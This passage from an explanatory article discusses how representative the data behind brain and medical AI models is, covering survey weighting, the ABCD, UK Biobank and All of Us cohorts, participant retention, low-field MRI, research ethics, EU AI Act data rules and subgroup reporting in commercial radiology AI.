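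When researchers know or can estimate each person's chance of taking part, they can weight that person's data by the inverse of that chance. Someone who had a 1 in 100 chance then represents 100 people, and someone who had a 1 in 1,000 chance represents 1,000. These weights make a sample resemble its population, whereas Lal Khakpoor and colleagues used weights in training to favour one group.

Weighting makes estimates less precise. Suppose a study has 900 people from one group and 100 from another, but the groups are equally large in the population. To give each group half the total, the weights are 500/900 = 0.556 for people in the larger sample and 500/100 = 5 for people in the smaller one. The effective sample size is

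$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900 \times 0.556^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

Suppose a study samples 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and the two groups are equally large in the population. If scores are equally spread in both groups, the weighted average is only as precise as an average from 360 people sampled in the right proportions. Recruiting 500 people from each group would have given the precision of the full 1,000. Weighting also adds no information about the underrepresented group, whose average still depends on 100 people.

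Weighting cannot help if a group is completely absent, because there is nobody to weight. It can even make an estimate worse if the people who took part differ from the rest of their group. Suppose both groups in the example truly average 100 on a test, but the 100 participants from the smaller group average 105 because those with less free time could not attend. The unweighted average is 100.5, but the weighted average is 102.5 because weighting gives more influence to people who do not represent their group.

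### ABCD: schools, targets and dropout

Each ABCD site needed a scanner and a research team, so the organisers chose the 21 sites for their expertise and equipment, not at random. According to *A Guide for Population-based Analysis of the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD)* (Heeringa and Berglund, 2019), they then recruited most children through a random sample of schools, generally within about 50 miles of a site. They stratified the schools by race and ethnicity, by the share of pupils who qualified for subsidised lunches, and by whether the school was urban or rural.

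According to the ABCD Study's *Study Participation* page, the selected schools gave information packets to all families with children aged 8 to 10, and the study paid families for their time. *Recruiting the ABCD sample* explains that staff compared the growing sample with the targets and adjusted recruitment as they went. In the second year they made a particular effort to find lower-income families.

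This worked well for age, sex and the largest racial and ethnic groups, but less well for other characteristics.

| Characteristic | ABCD | US children of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 40.7% | 27.3% |
| Two working parents | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Asian, Native American or Pacific Islander | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| Living in the West | 34.3% | 24.1% |
| At school in a rural district | 12.5% (expected) | 17.5% |

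Part of the income gap may be an artefact. The national figures come from a census survey covering 2011 to 2015, while ABCD recruited from 2016 to 2018. Neither set of incomes is adjusted for inflation or for the higher cost of living near the sites. But Heeringa and Berglund also give reasons to expect a real gap. A school's share of subsidised lunches did not always reflect the income of a child's family, and better-off parents probably find it easier to consent and to bring a child to a day of scans and tests.

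The rural figures give a rough idea of how much oversampling can help. About 9% of pupils around the sites attended rural schools. Oversampling those schools raised the expected rural share of the sample to 12.5%, which closed about two fifths of the gap with the national share.

To build the weights, the ABCD team combined its data with records of 376,370 children from the census survey. It then used logistic regression to estimate each child's probability of being in ABCD based on age, sex, race or ethnicity, family income, family type, household size, parents' employment and region. A child's initial weight was the inverse of this probability. The average weight was 688, since about 11,900 children represented 8.2 million.

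In one of Heeringa and Berglund's two examples, a 9-year-old Black girl in New England, with two working parents and a family income between $100,000 and $199,000, had a weight of 297. In the other, the largest weight, 4,828, belonged to the profile of a 10-year-old Asian girl in the South whose parents were both out of work and had an income between $25,000 and $49,000. The team then trimmed the weights, raising those below 188 and lowering those above 1,653, so that a few children could not dominate the results. After trimming, the second girl stood for about a third as many children as the model had estimated. Trimming makes averages more stable but leaves some of the original gap in place. The last step, raking, adjusted the weights until the totals for age, sex and race or ethnicity matched the census figures exactly.

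The initial weights had a standard deviation of 380, which implies an effective sample of about 9,100 out of 11,874. The loss is small because recruitment had already come close to the national mix. Clustering could reduce the effective sample far more, because children at the same site resemble each other. With an average of $m$ children per site and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of an average grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 565 children per site, a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the effective sample to about 1,800. Adding sites would help more than adding children at the same 21 sites.

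The weights also correct only for the characteristics used to build them. They leave out the mother's education, because the two surveys asked about it differently. They also leave out any information about a child's neighbourhood or school, so they cannot directly correct the shortage of rural children. Heeringa and Berglund say the weights will remove bias from a brain measure only to the extent that the measure is related to the eight characteristics. They would have liked national figures on measures such as the size of the parents' amygdala (a structure involved in emotion) at the same age, but no such figures exist. *Why weight?* (Gard and Hyde, 2023) offers guidance on when analyses of ABCD should use survey weights and when a model that accounts for the grouping of children is enough.

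ABCD has kept an unusually large share of its participants. Retention was 95% in May 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *10 Years of the ABCD Study* (2026). By comparison, *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* reports dropout of 10% to 50% in long-running neuroscience studies. ABCD's data collection was almost complete by May 2026. NBDC Data Hub's *ABCD 7.0 Release Announcement* describes data from the whole cohort up to the five-year visit and from nearly the whole cohort at the six- and seven-year visits.

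Children who stay enrolled in ABCD can still miss visits or tests. *The role of sleep deficiency in the relationship between adverse childhood experiences* reports data for 11,868 children at the start and 10,336 (87%) three years later. The losses are larger and more uneven for complete sets of cognitive tests. *Enhancing Within-Person Estimation of Neurocognition and the Prediction of Externalizing Behaviors* used the 5,232 children who had every score at the two-year visit, of whom 57.9% were white, 18.9% Hispanic and 11.0% Black. They made up about 49% of the white children who enrolled, 41% of the Hispanic children and 32% of the Black children. Some of the others may have attended but not finished a test. A model trained only on complete records would learn from a less representative group than the one ABCD recruited, and weights made for the first visit would not correct the difference.

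### UK Biobank: half a million volunteers

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank sent about 9.2 million invitations to people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres. About 503,000 (5.5%) took part. They were less likely than other people their age to smoke, to be obese or to live in a deprived area. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was lower than the national rate by 46% among men and 56% among women.

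UK Biobank's organisers have argued that a study can find valid links between risk factors and disease without a representative sample. This is true if the link is the same among volunteers as among everyone else, but differences in who volunteers can change it. Suppose half of a population is highly educated, and 80% of the highly educated and 60% of the rest are healthy. Suppose also that 8% of the highly educated volunteer, whatever their health, while among the rest, 4% of the healthy and 1% of the ill volunteer. The overall response rate is 5.4%, close to UK Biobank's.

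| Education | Healthy in the population | Healthy among volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 80% |
| Lower | 60% | 86% |

Among the volunteers, less education appears to go with better health. A model trained on their data would learn the reverse of the true relation. Mailing more invitations would only make the wrong estimate more precise if the pattern of response stayed the same. Weighting by education alone would not help, because the distortion occurs among people with the same education. The weights would have to include health, which requires a national survey that measured health in the same way.

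UK Biobank has an advantage over ABCD in follow-up because it tracks illness and death through National Health Service records, even for most participants who never return. Brain scans, however, require another visit. UK Biobank completed its 100,000th scan in July 2025. The people scanned, about a fifth of the original volunteers, were therefore selected a second time, by whether they were willing and well enough to travel to a scanner.

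### All of Us: recruiting the people other studies missed

All of Us opened to adults across the United States in 2018 with a target of one million participants. It recruits through hospitals, community health centres and its website. Because anyone eligible can sign up, the programme has no fixed list of invited people from which to calculate a response rate.

The programme counts racial and ethnic minorities as underrepresented, along with people over 65, people with low incomes or little schooling, rural residents, people with disabilities, and sexual and gender minorities. Of the roughly 245,000 participants whose genomes were analysed in a 2024 paper, 77% belonged to at least one of these groups and 46% to a racial or ethnic minority. The 77% figure is a poor measure of ethnic diversity because it includes white participants who qualify on other grounds, such as age.

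All of Us deliberately overrepresents some groups, so its minority groups are large enough to study separately. For many models, this matters more than matching the national proportions, but estimating a national average still requires weights. The participants are also volunteers, so a low-income participant may be more trusting of medicine, or more often ill, than other people with the same income.

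The All of Us programme's February 2025 data release covered more than 633,000 people. By then its annual budget had fallen from about $540 million in 2023 to about $160 million. The programme collects health records, questionnaires, blood samples and some online cognitive tests, but it does not routinely scan brains, so it can't supply the training data missing from ABCD or UK Biobank. It could, however, help researchers estimate how participants in those studies differ from other people.

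### What brings people in and keeps them

*Measuring retention within the adolescent brain cognitive development (ABCD)SM study* (Feldstein Ewing, Dash and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence about the obstacles to taking part. It compared families who came on time with those who came late, missed visits or withdrew. Late visits were most strongly related to distance from the site, race and parents' education. Missed visits were more common among families with lower incomes and less education. Parents whose main language was Spanish withdrew slightly more often.

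These findings suggest paying for travel, offering visits closer to home and employing staff who speak a family's language, but they are correlations and don't show how much any of these would help. The team also found that families who had joined one of ABCD's additional studies missed fewer visits. The extra contact may have kept them involved, or the keenest families may have been more likely to join. Randomly assigning families to different kinds of support would distinguish between these explanations.

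Studies can avoid uneven dropout. *Retaining Adolescent and Young Adult Participants in Research During a Pandemic* describes NCANDA, a study of 831 young Americans at five sites. Over five years, racial and ethnic groups completed similar numbers of interviews and scans, and more than 90% of each group completed at least three assessments. Staff phoned participants between annual visits and collected some data through an app. NCANDA had far fewer participants than ABCD, so its staff could probably give each one more attention.

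All of Us works with community organisations and local clinics, offers its materials in Spanish, pays $25 for a visit and returns genetic results to participants who want them. It introduced these methods together, so it is unclear which of them helped it reach minority groups. Recruitment for EEG studies also depends on equipment that works with all types of hair.

### Scanning where there are few scanners

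Recruitment for an MRI study can fail if the nearest scanner is hundreds of miles away. Research scanners usually have a magnet of 3 tesla, need a shielded room and cost millions of dollars to buy and install. Portable scanners with a field of 0.064 tesla, nearly 50 times weaker, run from an ordinary wall socket and can be wheeled to a patient. Researchers have used them in several African countries, for example in the Khula study of infant development in South Africa and Malawi.

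Low-field MRI scanners produce much less detailed images than stronger scanners, and they are better suited to measuring the size of large brain structures than functional connectivity. Software can sharpen the images by predicting what a stronger scanner would have shown. If that software was trained mainly on scans of Western people, it could make other people's brains look more like Western brains than they are.

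A dataset that combines low-field scans from Malawi with high-field scans from the United States would also have the same problem as the pooled Alzheimer's data, where the population and the scanner change together. Scanning some people in each country on both kinds of scanner would let researchers estimate the scanner's effect separately from the population's.

Conventional hospital scanners are another source of data from underrepresented groups. BraTS-Africa, a public collection of brain tumour scans from African patients, lets developers test tumour-outlining software on images from the hospitals where doctors might use it. But hospital archives fill only part of the gap, because people scanned for a suspected tumour can't replace healthy participants in a study of memory or development.

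### Reasons to refuse

Some people avoid research studies for good reasons. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment even after penicillin became standard. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for research on diabetes, and scientists later used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. The tribe sued, and in 2010 Arizona State University agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples.

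Hanley and colleagues cite the Havasupai case as a warning for brain foundation models. A dataset of labelled seizures was once useful mainly for seizure research, so participants could roughly foresee how their recordings would be used. Developers can train a foundation model without labels and adapt it to almost any use. Recordings that patients gave for medical research could help train a model that a company later adapts to monitor its workers' attention.

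Misuse of shared data has already affected ABCD. In 2026 the ABCD Study told its participants that people without authorisation had obtained data from research supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and used it to promote what the study called an unethical agenda. The study said there had been no data breach and no personally identifiable information had been compromised. But removing names does not stop people from using a group's data against it, and the groups with most to fear are often those that researchers most want to recruit.

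Tighter security also makes data harder to access. Researchers who want ABCD data must apply, complete training and attest that their computers meet a federal security standard. Researchers whose institutions can't meet the standard were due to get access through a secure online system in spring 2026. The ABCD Study's *Data Sharing* page gave autumn as the new date and attributed the delay to a security review. Hanley and colleagues note that complicated access rules favour institutions with legal and administrative staff. Communities could therefore supply data that researchers at their own universities struggle to use.

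Hanley and colleagues propose that consent forms for new recordings openly mention general-purpose training and possible commercial use. They want developers to check the original terms for old recordings, and to follow the strictest terms when combining datasets. This would protect participants but could also widen representation gaps. If communities with a history of mistreatment negotiate stricter terms, developers may leave their data out.

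A related objection is that companies profit from data that patients provided and public money paid for. Hanley and colleagues are wary of paying people for their brain data, because this would put the most pressure on those who need the money. They prefer returns to the communities and institutions involved, such as cheaper access to the resulting products in poorer areas or shared research facilities. Paying people for the time and travel a visit requires is different, because participants spend that time and money whatever happens to the data.

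The most common practical objection is cost. In the earlier example, a study that recruits nine to one and then weights would need 2,778 people, including 278 from the scarcer group, to match the precision of 500 people from each group. Recruiting equal numbers is cheaper unless each person from the scarcer group costs more than nine times as much to recruit and scan as each person from the other group. This comparison assumes that the groups are equally large in the population. For a group that makes up 5% of a country, recruiting equal numbers would be a wasteful way to estimate a national average, though still a good way to learn how a model performs for that group.

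### Laws, standards and what developers report

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the people and places where the system will operate. Developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. As passed in 2024, the Act would apply these rules from August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from August 2027 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

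The Act does not say how representative data must be. Ceccon and colleagues point out that it requires developers to look for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination but does not say how, so developers can't be sure what would count as enough. Even data that matched the population perfectly could contain false labels, which in their experiments did more harm than missing people.

The STANDING Together recommendations, published in December 2024 after consultation with more than 350 people from 58 countries, are voluntary but more specific. Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for creators of health datasets and cover what to document, including who is in the data, who is missing and why. The other 11 are for developers, who should identify groups at risk of harm and test their systems on those groups.

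A 1993 US law requires the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to include women and minority groups in the clinical research it funds. But in 2025 NIH cancelled hundreds of grants that it associated with diversity, equity and inclusion, and that August the Supreme Court let the cancellations go ahead while lawsuits continued. A scientist could have a legal duty to recruit minority participants and still lose funding for research into why they are underrepresented.

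No rule specific to brain foundation models exists yet. Hanley and colleagues propose that developers publish a standard description of each training dataset, covering participants, equipment and any missing groups. Developers would also test accuracy by group after pretraining and after each adaptation, and try to determine whether any gap comes from sensors, recruitment, labels or the model. If the documentation is inadequate or a gap persists, they would limit the model's use. Old archives will make this difficult. Hanley and colleagues cite an analysis of 11.4 million records in two biomedical repositories, which found that most descriptive fields followed no common standard.

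Practice in commercial radiology AI is far from these proposals. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial products. Only 77 of the studies gave both the number of patients in each demographic group and the product's accuracy for that group.

| Characteristic | Studies giving patient numbers by group | Studies also giving accuracy by group |
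|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 (excluding single-sex studies) | 59 |
| Age | 79 of 545 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |

Neither newer studies nor those funded by the manufacturer were more likely to report accuracy by group. The search ended in November 2024, so the review can't show whether reporting has improved since. Regulators' files may be no better. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the products it examined in Japan. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, describes limited subgroup analysis in the research behind devices cleared in the United States.

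Walston and colleagues calculated how much an overall figure can hide. If a product finds a share $S$ of all cases, and a group makes up a share $x$ of the patients, the lowest possible share it finds in that group is

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{x}$$

In a typical result, one chest X-ray product found 84% of cases overall, and women made up 47% of patients. If every missed case were a woman's, the product would find only 66% of the cases among women. It could miss every case in a group that makes up 14% of patients. These worst-case figures assume that each group's share of the ill patients equals its share of all patients.

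Even if studies reported more results by group, those results would be imprecise where the groups are too small. Walston and colleagues estimated that a tuberculosis study needs about 139 ill patients of each sex to measure a detection rate of 90% to within five percentage points. By their criteria, 14 of 21 datasets may have been too small. Comparing the sexes takes more people than measuring each separately. With 139 ill patients of each sex, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 points, such as 90% for men and 78% for women. Detecting a five-point gap as reliably would take about 680 ill patients of each sex, or 6,800 patients of each sex if a tenth have the disease. Few single studies are that large. Researchers could reach these numbers by pooling studies, but only if each study publishes its results by group.
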